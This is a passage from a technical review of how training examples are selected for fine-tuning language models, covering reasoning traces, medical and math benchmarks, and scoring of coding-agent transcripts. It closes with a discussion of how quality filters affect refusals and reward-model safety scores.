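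The gap of seven problems between s1K and the evenly spread set is harder to attribute to chance. This comparison is also the most informative, because both sets draw evenly from the fields and differ mainly in s1K's exclusion of easy questions and preference for long traces (the 384 trusted examples are another difference). Difficulty therefore seems to help once the selection is diverse, while diversity alone did not change the AIME score. Length alone can't explain the result, since the model trained on the longest traces solved only ten problems.

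Training on all 59,000 examples did about as well as training on s1K but took 394 H100 hours instead of 7. That is a good reason for a developer with limited compute to select examples, but it doesn't show that the other 58,000 were harmful.

*Z1* (2025), a study of reasoning about code, found that a model trained on the longest traces spent longer thinking at test time than one trained on a random sample. Selecting by length therefore partly determines how much compute the model uses on each question, and more compute can raise accuracy even if the examples are no better in any other way.

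### Predicting a trace's value from its beginning

Long traces are expensive to score. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, use only the first part of each one. A trace usually starts by restating the problem, and the researchers argue that a model's grasp of a hard problem is fragile even at that stage. Their method has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the pretrained model's weights until its loss on the first 100 tokens doubles or triples. Use this loss to divide each source into easy and hard examples, and discard the easy ones.
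2. Take more examples from the sources with higher losses.
3. Move the weights several steps beyond where fine-tuning would take them, and record each example's loss on its first 1,000 tokens at each step. Cluster examples with similar patterns of loss, which should have similar gradients.
4. From each cluster, take the four examples whose loss rises most.

In the main test, they selected from 23,493 medical questions with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the selected examples and averaged its accuracy over ten medical benchmarks. With 1,000 examples, their method reached 57.7% and random selection 55.1%, each with a reported variation of 0.1 points. With 250 examples, the method did about as well (55.9%) as random selection did with 2,000 (55.7%). The method clearly beat random selection on a pool from which the dataset's developers had already removed easy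 questions and wrong answers.

On mathematics, the method scored 43.9% and random selection scored 43.1%. This difference is smaller than the variation of 2 to 3 points, so the method showed no measurable benefit. The pool had already been heavily filtered for difficulty and diversity, which may have left little to gain.

With Llama 3.1 8B on the medical data, the method beat random selection by 2.8 points and a set chosen by language models for difficulty and diversity by 4.4. Much of this advantage came from one benchmark, PubMedQA, where the set chosen by language models scored only 32.0%. On the other nine benchmarks, that set and the method both averaged about 55.4%, and random selection averaged 53.8%.

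Jin and colleagues also removed the components one after another, using Qwen and the medical data:

| Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 57.7 |
| Without choosing examples whose loss rises most | 56.5 |
| Also without clustering | 55.3 |
| Also without favouring harder sources | 55.0 |
| Also without the difficulty filter | 54.1 |
| Random baseline | 55.1 |

The difficulty filter alone did no better than random selection, and the gains came from combining it with the later steps. This agrees with the s1K results. With every component removed, the selection should also be random, but it scored a point below the random baseline. Either the two differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain, or scores vary by more than the reported 0.1 points.

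The method processes 91% fewer tokens than competing methods on the mathematics data, but that figure covers only the scoring. The third step needs an already fine-tuned model, and in the medical experiment the researchers used one trained on the full dataset. A less thoroughly trained model also worked reasonably well, though a developer without one has to count the compute needed to train it.

### Transcripts of coding agents

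A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has solved a task. Developers often train smaller models on the transcripts of stronger agents, keeping those whose final code passes the tests. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether some successful transcripts are better to train on than others. An agent can reach a correct fix after opening the same file ten times, and a model trained on that transcript learns to reopen files too.

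Their score uses no language model. It is a weighted average of simple measurements in four groups, with weights the researchers set by hand:

- Information focus (40%) is high when the agent's attention narrows to a few files and a smaller body of evidence.
- Intent-action alignment (25%) is the share of steps in which the action matches the stated plan. A parser with a fixed word list works out whether the agent intends to read, edit, run or search.
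- Policy dynamics (25%) rewards varied use of tools, a first successful edit between 20% and 50% of the way through, and a change of approach after an error.
- A guardrail (10%) penalises loops, repeated errors and transcripts with no real edit.

The researchers scored 155,144 successful transcripts and drew sets of 1,024 from the 38,382 that were short enough for training. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model on each set and tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems.

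| Training transcripts | pass@1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 122 |
| Random | 24.8 | 124 |
| Lowest scores | 21.8 | 109 |
| Shortest | 24.2 | 121 |
| Highest scores | 27.6 | 138 |
| High scores, lengths matched to the random set | 27.0 | 135 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o as judge | 28.4 | 142 |
| Highest scores, without policy dynamics | 25.8 | 129 |
| Highest scores, without information focus | 24.6 | 123 |
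| Highest scores, without intent-action alignment | 23.0 | 115 |

Most of the gain remained when the lengths were matched, a control that many of the chat studies lacked. Training on the low-scoring transcripts left the model worse than no training, although every transcript ended in a correct fix. Passing the tests is therefore a minimum standard for transcripts, as it is for single programs.

The last row is the most surprising: without intent-action alignment, the selected data did worse than random data and worse than no fine-tuning. Perhaps orderly-looking transcripts score well on the remaining measurements even when the agent's reasoning has little to do with its actions. If so, a composite score can depend heavily on a component that makes up only a quarter of it, and a developer who drops that component to save effort could end up with a harmful filter.

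Chance could also have contributed, since the researchers trained each model only once. The difference between two scores near 25% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is as large as the lead over random selection, though testing on the same problems reduces that error. The paper also reports a larger benefit on hard problems, but this is based on solving three of 45 instead of one.

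GPT-4o did slightly better than the structural score, whereas in the chat experiments direct scoring by a language model often did worse than random selection. Here the judge had a detailed rubric, and every candidate was a successful attempt at the same kind of task, so its choices could not change the mix of tasks. Judging the 38,382 transcripts would cost about 2,750 dollars, compared with well under a dollar for the structural score, so the small improvement may not justify using the judge on a large pool.

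### Truthfulness and refusals

The chat-selection experiments mostly measured chat ratings, knowledge, mathematics and code, although DEITA's also found a gain on TruthfulQA.

For safety, Qi and colleagues give the most direct comparison with random selection. They also trained reward models on their selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. RewardBench's safety section includes harmful requests, which the better response refuses, and harmless requests that only sound dangerous, which the better response answers.

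| Dataset | Safety: random | Safety: smallest gaps | Reasoning: random | Reasoning: smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 77.0 | 80.6 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Skywork | 77.8 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 61.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.8 | 76.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| RLHFlow | 79.1 | 82.2 | 75.6 | 69.9 |

Selecting hard pairs raised safety accuracy on all four datasets, and the results were also better than those from training on all the pairs. Reasoning accuracy, which covers mathematics and code, fell on three of the four. A developer who looked only at the safety scores would miss that drop. These are tests of reward models, so they don't show whether a chat model trained on the same pairs would refuse more harmful requests or fewer harmless ones.

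Quality filters for SFT data could plausibly remove good refusals. A good refusal is often two sentences long, so it would rank low by response length, and a scorer that rewards detail, like Evol Quality, might also rate it poorly. Losing refusals could matter a great deal, since Tülu 3's safety score fell far without its safety data. A filter could also make the opposite error and keep polite refusals of harmless requests. As with code, developers can count the refusals before and after filtering and test the trained model on harmful and harmless requests separately.
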